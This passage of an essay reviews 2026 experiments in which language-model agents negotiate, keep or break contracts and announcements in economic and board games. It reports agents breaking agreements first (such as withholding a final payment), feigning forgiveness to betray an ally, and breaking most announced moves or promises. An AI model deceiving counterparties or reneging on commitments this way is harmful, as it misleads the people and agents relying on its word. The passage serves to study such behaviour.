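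- **Coded points.** Each player can promise the other up to 20 of its points if it finishes, and a program transfers them at the end.

Coded trades raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with coded trades, but only 46% with plain-language trades.

Coded and plain-language contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four, so they had to make further deals during play. They agreed on 1.4 such deals per game under coded contracts and 0.7 under plain-language ones. When agents under a plain-language contract turned down a trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under a coded one. They could not rewrite the contract, but they could have added to it, and by treating it as complete, they missed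 gains that both players could have had.

On boards where one player could finish alone, coded trades raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. So the stronger players failed to use their bargaining power, unlike the buyers in the hold-up game. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to plan a route and negotiate terms at the same time. The models were also older than Opus 5.5 and Sol. Results were less even when the terms were simpler. On 39% of these boards, the points contract had only one player giving points to the other.

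In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. Each agent proposes payments that depend on what the players do, for example that anyone who defects must pay 2 to the other player. The agents vote on the proposals, and the winning contract takes effect if everyone accepts it. Six models achieved 7% of the gain that full cooperation would bring without contracts, and 80% with them.

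The agents could not reopen these contracts under the rules, but that restriction matters less here than in the hold-up game. A defector pays another player, so this kind of contract should survive renegotiation, like the damages clause in the first section.

Tewolde and colleagues also let the agents play repeatedly without a contract. The agents achieved 59% of the possible gain with a fixed partner, but only 23% to 32% when partners changed each round and agents could see one another's records. The proof that repetition can sustain cooperation uses grim trigger, but the agents couldn't talk between rounds, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would agree to cancel a punishment.

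### Agreements that nobody enforces

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), AI agents acting as a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract for 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Ingredient prices can change, food can spoil, and some supplies may not arrive. The agents write the terms in ordinary language, and nobody enforces them.

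Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 15% of the contracts left someone worse off than with no deal, and none included a clause for shortages or other surprises unless the prompt encouraged it. Such clauses matter more when the parties can't renegotiate, and these agents couldn't talk after signing.

Sajja and colleagues tested whether the agents would keep a contract by giving them 180 ready-made ones and pairing them with computer programs. When the program kept to the contract as long as the model did, the models broke it first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, and it typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food. An Opus 5 caterer delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, and then stopped.

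Withholding the last payment is unilateral revision, since the caterer would never agree to it. The caterer's case is less clear. A human caterer whose costs had risen might have asked for a higher price, and a customer who needed the food might have agreed. Under the rules, the agent could only lose money or break the contract. But the models broke contracts that were easy to keep about as often as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain most of the breaches.

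Breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games when the agents were prompted not to break a contract first, or told that they would deal with the partner again. The agents' profits usually fell too, which gave their owners a reason to leave such wording out of the prompt.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a board game in which agents can renegotiate freely. Four players fight over territory and can make private deals, such as agreeing not to attack each other, but no rule enforces these deals. The agents kept 70% of their agreements and human players kept 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players who appear to forgive a betrayal don't always return to cooperation. In one game, an agent pretended to forgive a partner that had betrayed it, renewed the alliance, accepted the partner's troops and then betrayed that partner to win.

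Announcements are an even weaker form of commitment, because nobody else has to agree to them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents announce their next moves over ten rounds of six different games. When all five agents were copies of the same model, they broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game.

Breaking an announcement can leave every player better off, as it did for copies of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in a game where diners split the bill equally. They announced that they would order the expensive meal but nearly always ordered the cheap one. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the same game but only 6% in the second, after seeing the results. In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, and the resulting differences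 in payoffs lasted all ten rounds.

A related study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, found that nine models broke a public promise in 56.6% of cases. The experimenters wrote the promises, so the figure may overstate how often models break promises they choose to make.

### Where the commitment comes from

Agreements in these experiments were certain to hold only when the rules of the game enforced them. In Yao and colleagues' study, agents under the non-renegotiable option had no move that would complete a sale after the option lapsed. In the studies by Wyse and Tewolde and their colleagues, the experimenters' software made the transfers. The agents chose to enter these contracts and sometimes wrote them, but they didn't have to resist the temptation to change them.

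The buyers' replies in the hold-up study suggest that they would not have resisted. If a clause forbade later sales but the agents could still make one, both would gain by ignoring the clause. So Yao and colleagues recommend the non-renegotiable option only if the parties can commit to it. Putting that option in code doesn't remove the problem if the agents can write a second contract that undoes the first.

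The seller's owner could instead instruct its agent never to accept less than 15 for an adapted good. If the buyer were sure of this, it would exercise the option and gain 7, so the seller could safely invest. But the buyer usually can't see the instruction, and once the option had lapsed, the owner would want to change the instruction. People who commit themselves by hiring a delegate face the same difficulty. Sajja and colleagues' results show that instructions can make an agent keep its word, but the other party still has to know that the instructions exist and won't change.

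All the hold-up games were one-shot, and the prompt gave both agents the good's exact value and the fact that the seller had no other customer. Companies rarely know this much about each other, and a seller that might have another buyer could credibly refuse an offer of 1. Companies that expect to trade again also have a reason to reward a supplier for investing.

A more direct test would let agents sign a clause forbidding later sales but leave them able to trade anyway. The payoffs would be the same as under the renegotiable option, so Opus and Sol would presumably ignore the clause. Other models might honor it, since some in *When Agents Lie* treated even a non-binding announcement as a commitment.
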